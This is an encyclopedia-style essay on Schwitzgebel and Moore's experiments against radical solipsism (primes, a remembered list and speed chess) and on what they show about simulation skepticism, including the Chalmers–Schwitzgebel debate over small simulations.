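# Schwitzgebel and Moore's "Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World" and simulation skepticism

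## The question the experiments were built to answer

*Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015) is a philosophy paper by Eric Schwitzgebel, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, and Alan T. Moore, his graduate student at the time of the experiments. It appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, on pages 564 to 582. Schwitzgebel and Moore wanted to know whether a person who doubts the existence of everything except their own experience could find evidence, in that experience alone, that something else exists.

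Schwitzgebel and Moore had worked on the question for some years before they published the paper. In it they thank the students of a seminar that Schwitzgebel taught in the winter of 2011, and they had already posed the question in almost its final wording in a 2012 blog post, *The External World*. Schwitzgebel later reworked the paper as a chapter of his 2024 book, *The Weirdness of the World*.

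The paper is partly a joke. Its narrator is Schwitzgebel, who doesn't assume during the experiments that anyone else exists. He calls his co-author "seeming-Alan", attributes a photograph of the two at the chessboard to a seeming camera held by a seeming Gerardo Sanchez, and addresses his readers on the condition that they exist. Each "seeming" also serves a serious purpose by marking something he isn't yet entitled to assume. The experiments are real, with hypotheses fixed beforehand and significance tests that Schwitzgebel worked out by hand. He competed against an apparent spreadsheet at spotting prime numbers, against apparent notes at remembering lists, and against seeming-Alan at chess, and he did worse each time.

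### What radical solipsism denies

Schwitzgebel and Moore argue against a single view they call radical solipsism, which holds that one's own stream of conscious experience is the only thing in the universe. On this view, there are no material objects, no other minds, and no unconscious side to one's own mind. They use "external world" to mean anything that exists beyond the stream, whatever it consists of.

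Most of the familiar skeptical stories are milder than radical solipsism. If I am dreaming, there is a sleeper, presumably with a bed and a brain. If Descartes's demon feeds me false sensations, there is a demon. If I live in a computer simulation, there is a computer, and probably someone who built it. In each story, something outside my stream of experience produces it, so if any of them were true, radical solipsism would be false. Doubt about memory is a separate matter, since a person can wonder whether the world began two seconds ago while fully granting that it exists now.

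The clause about the unconscious mind matters because it affects what counts as an external world. Schwitzgebel and Moore set aside a wider solipsism, which would admit an unconscious part of oneself and nothing further. They think philosophers have usually had the narrow version in view, and that the striking difference in what we can know lies between consciousness and everything else. This choice also makes the existence of an external world easier to establish. If some unconscious part of Schwitzgebel were secretly working out the primes to fool him, that part would count as an external world and the experiments would have succeeded. Their success therefore wouldn't show that tables and trees exist.

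Stephen Thornton defines solipsism differently. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, he describes the solipsist as someone who can attach no meaning to the idea of experiences other than their own. No experiment could give this solipsist evidence against their position, because they would not understand the hypothesis being tested. Schwitzgebel and Moore's solipsist understands what it would be for other things to exist, but holds that they don't. Thornton also remarks that no great philosopher has endorsed solipsism. Its interest lies in whether anyone can show it to be wrong.

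### Certainty, refusal and Russell's cat

Philosophers have mostly answered in one of two ways. Some have tried to prove with certainty that the external world exists. Descartes argued that his idea of a perfect God could only have come from a being that perfect, and that such a being would not deceive him about the world his senses seem to show. Few readers have accepted the first step. Kant argued that we could not be aware of our own existence as ordered in time unless we perceived something lasting outside us. Schwitzgebel and Moore find no clear argument for that claim. They ask why a sense of time couldn't be innate, or arise from overlapping experiences or from hallucinations of outside things.

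Others have declined to give the proof the skeptic wants. Hume conceded the argument and went to play backgammon. G. E. Moore (not Schwitzgebel's co-author) began *Proof of an External World* (1939) from Kant's complaint that the lack of a proof was a "scandal to philosophy". He then held up one hand, then the other, and declared that he had proved the existence of external things. A solipsist will reply that the existence of the hands is in dispute. Wittgenstein treated the external world as part of the framework within which any inquiry makes sense, so that wanting to prove it is a kind of confusion. Schwitzgebel and Moore call all of these fallback maneuvers. They might be the best we can do, but a proof that doesn't assume its own conclusion would be better, if there is one.

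Schwitzgebel and Moore follow a third approach, which they trace to Bertrand Russell. In "The Existence of Matter," a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell concedes that no logical absurdity follows from supposing that only he and his experiences exist. He adds that he cannot appeal to other people round the table who report seeing the same tablecloth, because their reports reach him only as more sights and sounds. Any evidence therefore has to come from within his private experience.

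Russell's example is a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. If it is a real animal, it walked across while nobody was looking. If it is only a set of "sense-data", Russell's term for the colours, sounds and feelings immediately present to a mind, it suddenly came into existence in the new place without crossing the room. The cat also gets hungry between meals, as a real cat would. If it is only sense-data, it is odd that its appetite grows while it does not exist, and patches of colour are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football". Russell thinks human speech makes the case stronger, since it is very hard to hear someone talk and suppose that no thought lies behind the words.

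This is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. Its conclusion is weaker than what Descartes and Kant promised, because the rejected hypothesis remains possible. Unlike G. E. Moore's argument from his hands, this method does not assume what is in dispute.

Schwitzgebel and Moore like Russell's strategy but have two complaints about how he carries it out. One is about simplicity. Russell calls the world of independent objects the simpler hypothesis, yet that world contains billions of people, many more billions of artifacts, and vastly more natural things, all behaving in complicated and often unpredictable ways. It is at least odd to call this simpler than a universe with one stream of experience. I think Russell has a partial answer, because his cat example is about how many unexplained coincidences we have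 to accept, rather than how many things exist. If the cat exists continuously, many of those coincidences are explained. Schwitzgebel and Moore also note that simplicity is a complicated matter. Their complaint shows that Russell needs to say which kind of simplicity he means and why that kind should settle the question.

The other complaint, which seems to me more damaging, is that people also dream of hungry cats and talking strangers, when there is no hunger and no stranger's mind. Russell replies in a single sentence that science can more or less account for dreams if we assume a physical world. But the solipsist can give a similar reply. If we assume solipsism, the cat and the stranger are imperfect projections of myself, and I can more or less account for them from what I know of myself by introspection. That account is sketchy, but so is the science of dreaming. Russell admits that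 his argument is "less strong than we could wish", and he supports it by adding that belief in outside objects is instinctive and conflicts with nothing else we believe. Schwitzgebel and Moore don't rely on this further support, and someone who has suspended the belief gets no evidence for it from being told that it is natural.

Later philosophers, including Laurence BonJour and Jonathan Vogel, have taken Russell's project further. Vogel points out that an object's being a sphere explains why it behaves like one, whereas a non-sphere that behaves like a sphere needs a longer explanation. Schwitzgebel and Moore agree, but they object that this work still has too little scientific detail and mostly concerns deceivers such as Descartes's demon, who would themselves be external things. They wanted a test in which solipsism and the view that an external world exists make different predictions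 before the results are known.

### What the experimenter may assume

No test can start from nothing. A skeptic who demands a proof of every premise will win any argument, so Schwitzgebel and Moore set out to refute only the solipsist, using premises that a solipsist could accept. They allow the experimenter four things:

- knowledge by introspection of his sensory experiences and of whatever else is happening in his stream of experience;
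- memories of experiences since the series of experiments began;
- the concepts he finds himself with, on the understanding that he doesn't know where they came from and does not presume that an external world supplied them;
- the general tools of reason and scientific evaluation, so far as they make no assumptions about things beyond his experience.

A follower of Wittgenstein would object to the third item. Thornton, for instance, argues that we learn words such as "pain" and "anger" in a shared language, from the behaviour of living people, so part of their meaning is that they apply to other people. On that view, a solipsist who uses such concepts already presupposes a world with others in it. Schwitzgebel and Moore do not try to rebut this. They use the concepts and leave their origin open, which is fair enough if the aim is to argue from premises the solipsist accepts. If Thornton is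 right, though, the solipsist cannot coherently combine those concepts with doubt about other people.

Above all, the experimenter may not assume that he, or anything else, existed yesterday, even though a lifetime of losing arguments and misplacing keys would seem to be far better evidence than one afternoon's chess. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for this restriction in the book version. He is curious whether he can build anything back up after cutting away the past along with everything external. And his memories of earlier days, if accurate, show that his memory is selective and unsystematic, so whatever happens to come to mind is not a good scientific sample.

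Because of this rule, all three experiments and the reasoning about them had to fit into one uninterrupted episode on a single day. Schwitzgebel therefore wrote most of the text in advance, in the present tense, with dummy results based on pilot runs, and then tried to think the thoughts in earnest as the real results came in. He treats even his memory of the preparations as open to doubt, reporting only that he now seems to remember having programmed a spreadsheet.

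### The ten of diamonds

There appears to be a much quicker way to refute solipsism. If nothing exists but my experience, it seems I should be able to control it at will. Schwitzgebel took what seemed to be a deck of cards and resolutely willed himself to draw the queen of clubs. He drew the ten of diamonds, and when he tried again for the book, he drew the seven of spades.

Schwitzgebel does not count either card as evidence. Some remarks in Locke, Berkeley and Fichte suggest that a solipsist would control everything he experiences, but radical solipsism is only a view about what exists, and it leaves open whether anyone controls it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of closing his eyes, or doing something that feels like closing them. He sees colours against a dark grey background, and they shift in ways he can neither predict nor control. Nobody supposes that there must be objects matching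 these colours. They may just be patterns in experience, some regular and some random.

He supports this by comparing the solipsist to a materialist. If the basic laws of physics had no further explanation and some events were irreducibly random, a materialist would not feel compelled to conclude that immaterial beings were at work. Similarly, a solipsist whose experience contains surprises need not conclude that something non-experiential causes them. I find this persuasive, and it answers many casual refutations of solipsism, including any that rest on stubbed toes or bad weather.

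If solipsism can explain any surprise, no experiment will count against it. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that a solipsist could make the view that safe in only two ways. The solipsist could predict nothing, but then the evidence will always favour a rival whose risky predictions come true. Or the solipsist could copy every prediction from the external-world hypothesis after the fact, adding nothing new. Neither is respectable by ordinary scientific standards. Schwitzgebel and Moore therefore test a version of solipsism that allows for colours the experimenter can't control, but predicts no sign of anything that reasons better than his conscious mind or retains details his mind has lost.

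### Why only some simulations are skeptical scenarios

Even if the experiments succeeded completely, they would not settle the nature of the external world. Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge this, and the candidates they list include matter, a god, an evil demon and "an ectoplasmic computer". The last is close to the simulation hypothesis, which Schwitzgebel discusses elsewhere. It is the claim that we are artificial minds living in a computer-generated world. If a "sim" (a conscious being who lives inside a simulation) lost at chess seventeen times, she would be right to conclude that something exists beyond her own experience.

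A skeptical scenario, as philosophers use the term, is a situation in which a large share of the beliefs we take for granted is false. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *1% Skepticism*, holds that being a sim does not by itself put anyone in such a scenario. He follows the philosopher David Chalmers, for whom cups, houses and rivers in a simulation still exist but have an unexpected underlying nature. Whether a sim is in a skeptical scenario depends on how much of the world the simulation contains and how long it lasts.

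In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) describes two extremes: a simulation of the entire observable universe, 93 billion light-years across, in microscopic detail and over billions of years, and a simulation of only you and your immediate surroundings that started five minutes ago and has five minutes left to run. Most everyday beliefs would be true in a large simulation, one that includes most of the Earth, its people and its past, but not in a small one. A simulation could be small because it contains only one city and the news from everywhere else is fake, because it began ten years ago with everyone's childhood memories already in place, or because most of the people in it are mock-ups with no experiences.

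An unstable simulation poses a different problem. However large it is, its makers may soon delete it, or its laws may be about to change in a way that destroys the world. Its inhabitants could be right about the past and about Milwaukee but badly wrong to expect that there will be a next week.

Some philosophers think large simulations pose more of a skeptical threat than this allows. Wolfgang Schwarz classes simulation scenarios in general as skeptical ones, and Susan Schneider argues in *Illusory world skepticism* (2024) that even a universe-sized simulation could be the work of a deceiver. But on anyone's account, including Chalmers's, a sim in a small or unstable simulation may be wrong about her childhood, her city or her prospects for tomorrow. She may still be right that she is not the only thing that exists.

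## Three experiments on primes, memory and chess

In each test, Schwitzgebel attempts something he expects to do badly and compares his performance with that of something apparently outside him. He then checks the results by slow, conscious work. Without this check, a solipsist could say that the apparent machine or opponent only seemed to do better.

### Guessing at primes

In the first experiment, Schwitzgebel seemed to remember having programmed Microsoft Excel to generate arbitrary numbers between 1000 and 4000, excluding any divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and to label a number "prime" or "nonprime". He generated twenty numbers and took about two seconds to guess whether each was prime. He then ran the apparent calculation to label them, and finally checked all twenty by hand. He reasoned that if nothing exists except his stream of experience, nothing can identify primes faster than he can,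 so the labels should be no more accurate than his guesses.

About 48% of the eligible numbers in that range are prime, so a guess either way would be right about half the time. Schwitzgebel mostly followed hunches, though 3913 (7 × 13 × 43) struck him as nonprime. According to his hand calculations, he classified 11 of the 20 numbers correctly, and the apparent spreadsheet classified 19 correctly.

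He compared the scores with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would divide the errors so unevenly. The forty answers contained ten errors, nine of them his. If ten errors fell at random among forty answers, the probability that at least nine would be his is

[C(20,1) × C(20,9) + C(20,10)] / C(40,10) = 3,543,956 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.0042,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives 0.0084. Schwitzgebel and Moore report a cautious hand-worked value of less than .02 and a later computer value of .008. In a second round with Roman numerals, Schwitzgebel scored 13 and the apparent spreadsheet again scored 19 (p = .044).

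When Schwitzgebel later checked his notes, he found that the spreadsheet's two apparent misses were his own mistakes, one in a long division and one in converting a Roman numeral. The apparent spreadsheet had been right all forty times. Correcting the mistakes also moves his own score up or down by one in each round, depending on what he had guessed about those two numbers. Even if both changes went in his favour, the p-values would fall to about .003 and .02. An earlier trial in June 2011 had a similar result. He scored 13 out of 20 against a perfect 20, as he reported in a post also called *The External World*.

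Stanisław Lem had imagined a similar test in his novel *Solaris* (1961), as Schwitzgebel and Moore discovered late in their work. A character who fears he has gone mad asks a satellite for a series of positions, hides the printout unread, and works out the figures himself. If the two sets of figures agree, he reasons, the station's computer must be real, because his brain could not secretly have done months of calculation. Lem's test would rule out more than Schwitzgebel's, since an unconscious mind might well be able to divide four-digit numbers. But it relies on knowing what a human brain can do, and Schwitzgebel has temporarily given up that kind of knowledge.

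### Checking a forgotten list

The second experiment tests whether something retains details that Schwitzgebel has forgotten. Seeming-Alan read him 20 three-digit numbers, twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick out the 20 from a list of 40. They repeated this with 20 three-letter strings and a two-minute delay. He recalled 7 numbers and 8 letter strings, with no false recalls, and recognized 14 numbers and 18 letter strings. Seeming-Alan then showed him what were supposedly the original lists.

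On the solipsist's view, the lists had survived only so far as Schwitzgebel remembered them. Once he forgot an item, nothing determined what it had been, so the lists he now saw should match the forgotten items no better than chance. This prediction is difficult to test because it requires checking for a match with items he no longer remembered.

Schwitzgebel solved this by having seeming-Alan generate each list from a simple rule and reveal the rule only at the end. The numbers were the decimal digits of 1/2012, without the leading zeros. Since 1/2012 is 0.000497017892..., the list begins 497, 017, 892. The letters came from Martin Luther King's most famous speech, with every other letter left out, so that "I have a dream" becomes IAE, DEM. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that both complete lists followed their rules.

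The seven numbers he remembered hearing all belong to the 1/2012 sequence. Unless that is a coincidence, the thirteen numbers he could not recall also came from this sequence. The list he saw at the end came from it too. So the two lists agree even where his memory failed, and something other than his memory must have preserved either the numbers or the rule that generates them.

The check can fail, as it first did in an earlier trial (Schwitzgebel 2011). Seeming-Alan told Schwitzgebel that the numbers were the decimals of 1/1939, chosen for the year of G. E. Moore's "Proof". Schwitzgebel's long division matched the list for six places, but the seventh digit on the list was too large, so he tried 1/1938, which matched all sixty digits. It is hard to see this as a pattern he invented to suit himself, because the rule that worked was not the one he had been told to expect. But he was willing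 to search for a rule that fit, so the odds of finding one by luck matter.

Schwitzgebel and Moore estimate those odds in a footnote. They assume 1,000 equally likely three-digit items, so the chance that one particular rule matches exactly seven items out of twenty is roughly (1/1000)⁷ times the number of ways to choose 7 places from 20. They take that number to be about a million, which gives a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵. They then allow for a billion simple rules that seeming-Alan might have used, which raises the chance to one in a million.

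The number of ways to choose 7 places from 20 is actually 77,520, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 13 million. The formula also requires each remembered number to match at its own place in the list, but Schwitzgebel recalled the numbers in no set order. A rule would therefore fit if its twenty numbers included his seven anywhere. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14 ways to place seven different numbers in twenty places, or about 391 million. Multiplying by (1/1000)⁷ and by a billion rules raises the chance to about 1 in 2,500. For the eight letter strings, the same method gives about 1 in 200,000. These corrections come from an independent check and do not appear in the paper.

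The argument still holds despite these problems. A lucky fit would have to occur for both lists, and allowing for a billion rules is generous, since there are only 9,000 four-digit numbers by which to divide 1.

A solipsist might instead say that Schwitzgebel made up the rules when seeming-Alan announced them, and that they retroactively caused his earlier experiences. Schwitzgebel calls this desperate. A milder suggestion is that hearing the list directly caused the later experience of seeing it, with nothing in between to carry the information. He finds this gap in time "somewhat uncomfortable", but a solipsist who trusts memory already accepts such gaps. If I recall a number after two minutes of thinking about something else, radical solipsism provides no unconscious store that could have held it, so the earlier experience must have caused the recollection directly. The solipsist has more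 trouble explaining why the same sort of cause would bring back items Schwitzgebel could not recall, arranged by a rule he had not noticed.

### Seventeen defeats

For the third test, Schwitzgebel played seeming-Alan at speed chess, with about five seconds per move. If he directed all his conscious effort to one side of the board and nothing else existed, there should have been no better player on the other side, so he should not have lost more often than chance would allow. He lost 17 of 20 games, won 2 and drew 1 by stalemate. If each of the 19 decisive games were a coin toss, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction would be about .0007.

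Schwitzgebel had a motive to lose, since defeat would support the conclusion he preferred. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that an unconscious wish to lose would be something outside the stream of experience. A conscious wish should have been noticeable, but Schwitzgebel noticed a determination to win.

When Schwitzgebel first reported the result in 2012, one reader asked why chess was special and whether a faster typist, or Usain Bolt winning a sprint, wouldn't prove the same thing. Schwitzgebel replied that faster typing would do if he could establish it, but that fingers seeming to type very fast could be just a sequence in his experience. Good chess moves need more explaining, because each has to suit the position on the board. He could see afterwards why a move had beaten him, but he could not have found it himself.

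### Laws that run on meaning

The significance tests rule out luck, but a solipsist can still hold that experiences follow laws of their own, which could produce the same results every time. This solipsist could explain two hundred defeats at chess as easily as seventeen. Whether the experiments support an external world therefore depends on whether the necessary laws are believable.

Two earlier arguments show how much a solipsist can explain in this way. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined people living inside a cube whose sides they could never approach. Birds outside cast shadows on the translucent ceiling, and a system of mirrors casts matching shadows on one wall. Reichenbach thought the inhabitants would eventually infer that something outside caused both sets of shadows. Schwitzgebel objects that they could just as well conclude that the ceiling shadows act directly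 on the wall shadows.

Elliott Sober saw weaknesses in Reichenbach's argument and proposed a different one in 2011. Someone on a beach sees waves break and hears them crash. The sight doesn't cause the sound, because the crashing continues when she closes her eyes, and the sound doesn't cause the sight either. Sober challenges the solipsist to find an adequate common cause of both within experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this is possible, because the beachgoer's first beach-like experience could cause the next, and so on.

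Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that laws can link experiences directly. For example, when I seem to move my eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right. The afterimage of a bright object may have exactly the complementary colour, even if I have never noticed this. The solipsist doesn't have to know all these laws and may be unable to discover some of them.

But these laws connect surface features of experience, such as colour, shape and position. A law that produced the right labels in the first test could not work that way. The numerals 1867 and 3023, both prime, look no more like each other than either looks like 1387, which is not prime (19 × 73). The Roman numeral MMCCCXXXIII is also prime and looks like none of them. What the primes have in common depends on what the numerals mean, and Schwitzgebel had not worked out which were prime when the labels appeared. The law would have to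 be something like "show 'prime' whenever these squiggles stand for a prime number in some recognizable system". He finds this too arbitrary to be a basic law of the universe, and too remote from how the numerals look to follow from simpler laws about appearances. The memory test would need a law that removes parts of a speech without his noticing, and the chess games would need one that produces strong replies to his weak moves.

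He also considers a possible reply for the solipsist, that ordinary psychology contains strange connections of meaning too, as when an advertisement brings up a loosely related memory. He answers that we suppose neurons and other ordinary mechanisms underlie such associations, but the radical solipsist can't appeal to anything beneath experience to explain them.

This seems to be the crux of the paper. We expect basic laws not to depend on meaning largely because of what we know from physics and biology, and Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge that a solipsist's universe might have very different laws. If all that exists is a stream of thoughts and sensations, laws about meaning may be less surprising than in a universe of particles. But these laws would be about meanings the stream did not yet contain. The solipsist would also be adding each law only after seeing the result, whereas the external-world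 hypothesis predicted all three results in advance. That counts against solipsism but falls well short of refuting it.

### Which theory is simpler?

The solipsist may answer that it is worth accepting a few odd laws to do without the rest of the universe. Russell thought the external world was the simpler hypothesis, but Schwitzgebel argued in 2012 that the solipsist can dispute this. Suppose I turn a penny in my fingers while watching it. A real penny would explain why what I see matches what I feel. The solipsist can say that such sights and touches go together by law, and that this law may be shorter than the scientific account of eyes, skin, muscles and brain. Positing an external world may remove some coincidences, but a universe so large and detailed introduces many more.

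One reader responded that philosophers of science now try to minimize a theory's assumptions rather than the number of things in it, so a solipsist who replaces every object with the appearance of an object makes no fewer assumptions. Schwitzgebel did not want to give up counting things altogether. Another reader cited W. V. Quine's view that a theory is simple only relative to a set of concepts. Schwitzgebel agreed, and concluded that the case against solipsism needed different grounds.

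The experiments still rely on a kind of simplicity, because they reject the prime-number law as "too complex or arbitrary". But this judgment is much easier than the one Russell's argument required. We have to compare two explanations of a column of labels, and we can find one of them contrived without deciding whether a galaxy or a law of experience adds more complexity to a theory.

### Could the opponent be part of the stream?

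The solipsist could also reply that the better chess player is inside consciousness. A reader suggested this in 2012, drawing on games he had played against himself, turning the board after every move. In one game, playing White, he found a checkmate that he had not seen coming as Black. Perhaps seeming-Alan was a similarly divided part of Schwitzgebel's mind, working at the edge of his awareness.

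Schwitzgebel answered that if this part was unconscious, radical solipsism was false. If it was conscious, he should have been able to notice it by turning his attention to it, as one can with the hum of a refrigerator. He admitted that there might be a "sweet spot" where thinking is conscious but too faint to detect. But that thinking would also have to be much better at chess than the thinking he could detect, which he found strained without a clearer example.

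His reply is weaker than it looks, because it relies on his ability to notice what is in his own experience. Schwitzgebel is well known for doubting that ability in his other work, and he says in the book version that he is disregarding those doubts here, as the rules of the exercise allow. Someone who shares the doubts will take the hidden player more seriously, though it remains odd that the hidden thinking should be so much better than the rest of his thinking.

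Dreams raise a related problem, since anyone can dream of losing at chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that such dreams are vague about the moves or get them wrong, just as someone might dream of proving Fermat's last theorem without dreaming a proof. This reply seems to break Schwitzgebel's own rules, because he can know what his dreams are like only from memories of earlier days. He has a better answer that needs no such memories. He can imagine losing, but he can't make up the brilliant moves that would beat him. If he dreams such moves, some part of him outside his conscious experience must be good at chess, so radical solipsism is still false.

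Other readers pointed out in 2012 that computers win at chess, though few people think computers have minds. Schwitzgebel replied that he needed only to show that something exists outside his stream of experience. He added that there is "a mindedness behind chess-playing computers too", meaning the people who make them. He would need the second reply only if he wanted the games to establish another mind, and the paper takes a step toward that when it tentatively concludes that Alan exists.

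In a footnote to that conclusion, Moore agrees that he himself exists but isn't sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. In the small world of the experiments, Moore appears to be "some sort of chess-playing god", so he can't use losing at chess as evidence against solipsism. He could still try guessing primes against the spreadsheet. In a postscript to the book version, he suggests that he and Schwitzgebel switch roles for a while.

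## What observation can show about small simulations

Losing seventeen games of chess is good evidence against solipsism, but it doesn't help decide whether the opponent is a person or a program. We can make this exact with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. The result should multiply the odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio.

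Suppose seeming-Alan is a real opponent who wins 90% of the games that don't end in a draw. The probability that he wins a particular 17 of 19 such games and loses the other two is 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1², or about 0.0017. If each game is a coin toss, as Schwitzgebel and Moore expected on solipsism, the probability is 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.0000019. The ratio is

(0.9¹⁷ × 0.1²) / 0.5¹⁹ ≈ 870.

Someone who at first thought solipsism a thousand times more likely than a world containing a good opponent would end up close to even odds. The 90% figure is a guess close to the actual result, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. An opponent who wins 80% of the time gives a ratio of about 470.

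Suppose that Schwitzgebel is a sim and his opponent is a chess program that also wins 90% of the time. The result is as probable as it was with a real opponent, so the likelihood ratio between ordinary reality and this simulation is 1. He should therefore keep the same credence in being a sim that he had before the games. The other two experiments have the same limitation, since a simulated spreadsheet can divide as well as a real one and simulated notes can preserve a list.

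The experiments also can't show how big or how old the external world is. They needed only a board, a computer, some notes and an opponent. Schwitzgebel trusted no memory from before the experiments began, so the results would have been the same if the world had started that morning with his apparent memory of programming the spreadsheet already in place.

Once someone accepts that an external world exists, though, they may rely on their ordinary memories again, which gives them decades of apparent people and places to reason from. Schwitzgebel and David Chalmers disagree about how strongly this richer evidence favours a large simulation over a small one.

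### The Size Question

Schwitzgebel's Size Question asks how confident we may be, if we are sims, that our simulation is large enough for most of our everyday beliefs to be true. Optimists think we may be confident, but Schwitzgebel is a pessimist. He thinks a substantial part of whatever credence we give to being sims should go to small simulations, and he offers 10%, 50% and 90% as possible shares without choosing among them.

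An optimist needs evidence that billions of people exist. It isn't enough to treat the claim as a fixed point that needs no support, much as G. E. Moore treated the existence of his hands, because philosophers who defend such fixed points allow that the right discovery can overturn them. "No one has ever walked on the Moon" was once as secure as any. Learning that we are sims would surely be the kind of discovery that could overturn "billions of people exist." Pleading ignorance doesn't help the optimist either, because someone with no idea how large simulations tend to be can't be confident that ours is large.

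In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) accepts that small simulations would falsify many of our beliefs. He sees no such problem with large ones, even if machines built them to fool their inhabitants, because the tables in them would still be real. He says that machines that thought they had deceived anyone about tables would be "making a philosophical mistake".

In the one-city simulation that Schwitzgebel describes, the city has existed for a century, and its residents are real and talk to each other, but nothing lies beyond its edge, and a false screen hides this. Residents who leave the city cease to exist, then reappear with false memories of having been elsewhere. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers objected that this arrangement is not simple. Makers who simulate a whole world need only set up a few laws of nature and let them run, while those who simulate one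 city must keep everyone's false memories consistent with the fake news and the view from the city limits.

Schwitzgebel answers that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity. A planet contains many more objects, people and complicated events than a city does. Russell and the solipsist faced the same difficulty in deciding which kind of simplicity should count. Schwitzgebel also draws on Chalmers's concession that simulators who were mainly interested in us might simulate only the Solar System and supply the stars as patterns of light. He argues that if they would fake a galaxy to save effort, they might fake everything outside one city. They could also repair inconsistencies after the residents noticed them, and rewrite the residents' memories.

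A simulation could be small in time instead. Schwitzgebel imagines one that began on April 1, 2024, the date on his manuscript, with fossils, old buildings and archives already in place. Nobody in it would have had a childhood, and most of the people they thought of as dead would never have lived. Chalmers replied that the obvious way to produce the right fossils is to simulate the past in detail, in which case the past really happened. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can say whether simulating the past would be easier than making up a plausible starting point.

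These replies undermine the optimist's confidence, but they rest heavily on what simulators might find easy. Chalmers's 2024 paper challenges them on this point.

### Where the memories come from

Chalmers asks how the makers of the one-city simulation would produce the false memories. Suppose he is in New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. If only New York exists, his half of the conversation took place, but something had to generate the other half. He would soon have noticed a crude model, so he thinks the other half would have required something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel.

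The same goes for everyone else New Yorkers remember interacting with in depth. Those people talk about their own friends, who also appear on video, and the makers soon end up simulating billions of people. They might try simulating close relatives in full and more distant acquaintances only in outline, but it is unclear how a fully simulated sister would interact with a friend simulated only in outline. Chalmers therefore finds no natural stopping point between a "tiny" simulation, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes, and a simulation of most of the Earth. An isolated population in an earlier century might have been easier to simulate alone.

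This argument has the same form as the experiments, since both rely on the premise that rich detail needs a source. Schwitzgebel lost at chess to moves that his conscious mind could not have produced, so something else produced them. Likewise, a simulation of New York alone could not have produced the California half of the call, so something more must exist.

But the experiments established very little about the source. Something had identified the primes, and it could have been an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel's mind. Chalmers needs a source that makes the memories true. Suppose that simulators once ran a large simulation and then copied one resident, memories included, into a thousand separate rooms. Each copy's memories of San Francisco would have a rich source, but no copy would ever have been there, and there would be no San Francisco outside any of the rooms. In *1% Skepticism*,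 Schwitzgebel had already suggested that simulators might "cut and copy and splice and spawn variants off a template" instead of evolving people slowly on a simulated planet. Chalmers gives good reason to think that someone must create the detail once, but it doesn't follow that they must create it again for every simulation.

Very short simulations need less detail than long ones. Chalmers grants that we sometimes can't rule out being a person who has just woken up with only a vague sense of having lived a life. But he says this doesn't extend to even a single day of recalling many memories, reading many texts and talking to many people. Schwitzgebel offers an intermediate case, in which a few dozen people in a room listen to a philosophy talk. If some of them look up sports news on their phones, the simulators have to fake a few minutes of plausible results, but they don't have to fake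 a fossil record that nobody is checking. The listeners would seem to remember many full days, but the simulators need to supply only the memories that come to mind before the talk ends. Chalmers's point therefore counts much less against a small simulation that began ten minutes ago than against one that lasts.

Simulators could also tamper with their sims' minds, so that nobody noticed how shallow a friend's conversation was. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers describes a machine based on a real psychological effect called choice blindness. Experimenters ask a subject which of two people is more attractive, then act as if the subject had picked the other one. The subject often doesn't notice and explains a choice they never made. The machine would greatly strengthen this effect, so that someone could live a scripted life without noticing when the script overrode their decisions.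 Another machine would control the person's beliefs and desires directly.

Chalmers treats mind control as a separate problem, because it could happen without any simulation. Descartes's demon, who makes us doubt that two plus three is five, is an example. The experiments also have to assume that there is no mind control. If something could make a faulty long division look correct, Schwitzgebel's check on the primes would be worthless. But this assumption doesn't make mind control less likely, and Chalmers admits that simulation offers "an especially natural route" to it, since code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

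Even without mind control, he allows that if we are sims, the probability that our simulation is small is at least one in ten. He bases this partly on how many people large simulations contain. One in ten is the lowest share Schwitzgebel suggested, so the two philosophers disagree more about the reasons than about the answer.

### People with no minds

A simulation can also be small because it contains very few conscious people. In correspondence with Schwitzgebel in 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that we may already have evidence against being in one of these. Perhaps nobody can make a realistic replica of a human without simulating it in enough detail to make it conscious. If so, every realistic person we meet is evidence that we are not alone in a simulation.

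Schwitzgebel replied that he had been alone in his office for half an hour. If he had existed only that long, programs without consciousness could have produced all his apparent online interactions with people. Bostrom broadly agreed and added that, until we know more, the simulation hypothesis should make us somewhat more confident in a range of outlandish possibilities, including versions of solipsism.

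Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, describes a more thorough deception. You have an ordinary body on an ordinary planet, but everyone else is a kind of hologram that you can see, hear, touch and smell. Superintelligent machines made these "faux-folk", perhaps to study how the last human being behaves in company. The faux-folk have no mental life. Examining their brains wouldn't expose them, because the illusion could include convincing brains.

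The natural reply is that the best explanation of how other people behave is that they have minds. Helton claims that this reply is harder to defend than it looks, not that it must fail. Anyone who takes Bostrom's simulations seriously should also consider simulators who want simulated people who behave convincingly for their research but have ethical reasons not to give them minds.

Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, argues that Chalmers's defence of simulated tables does not extend easily to minds either. A simulated train can count as a train because a train is roughly whatever does what trains do, but fear of dying is more than whatever makes a body act afraid. A simulation could therefore contain every building in Milwaukee, and its only conscious resident could still be wrong about friendship, politics and religion, because beliefs about these depend on other people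 having minds.

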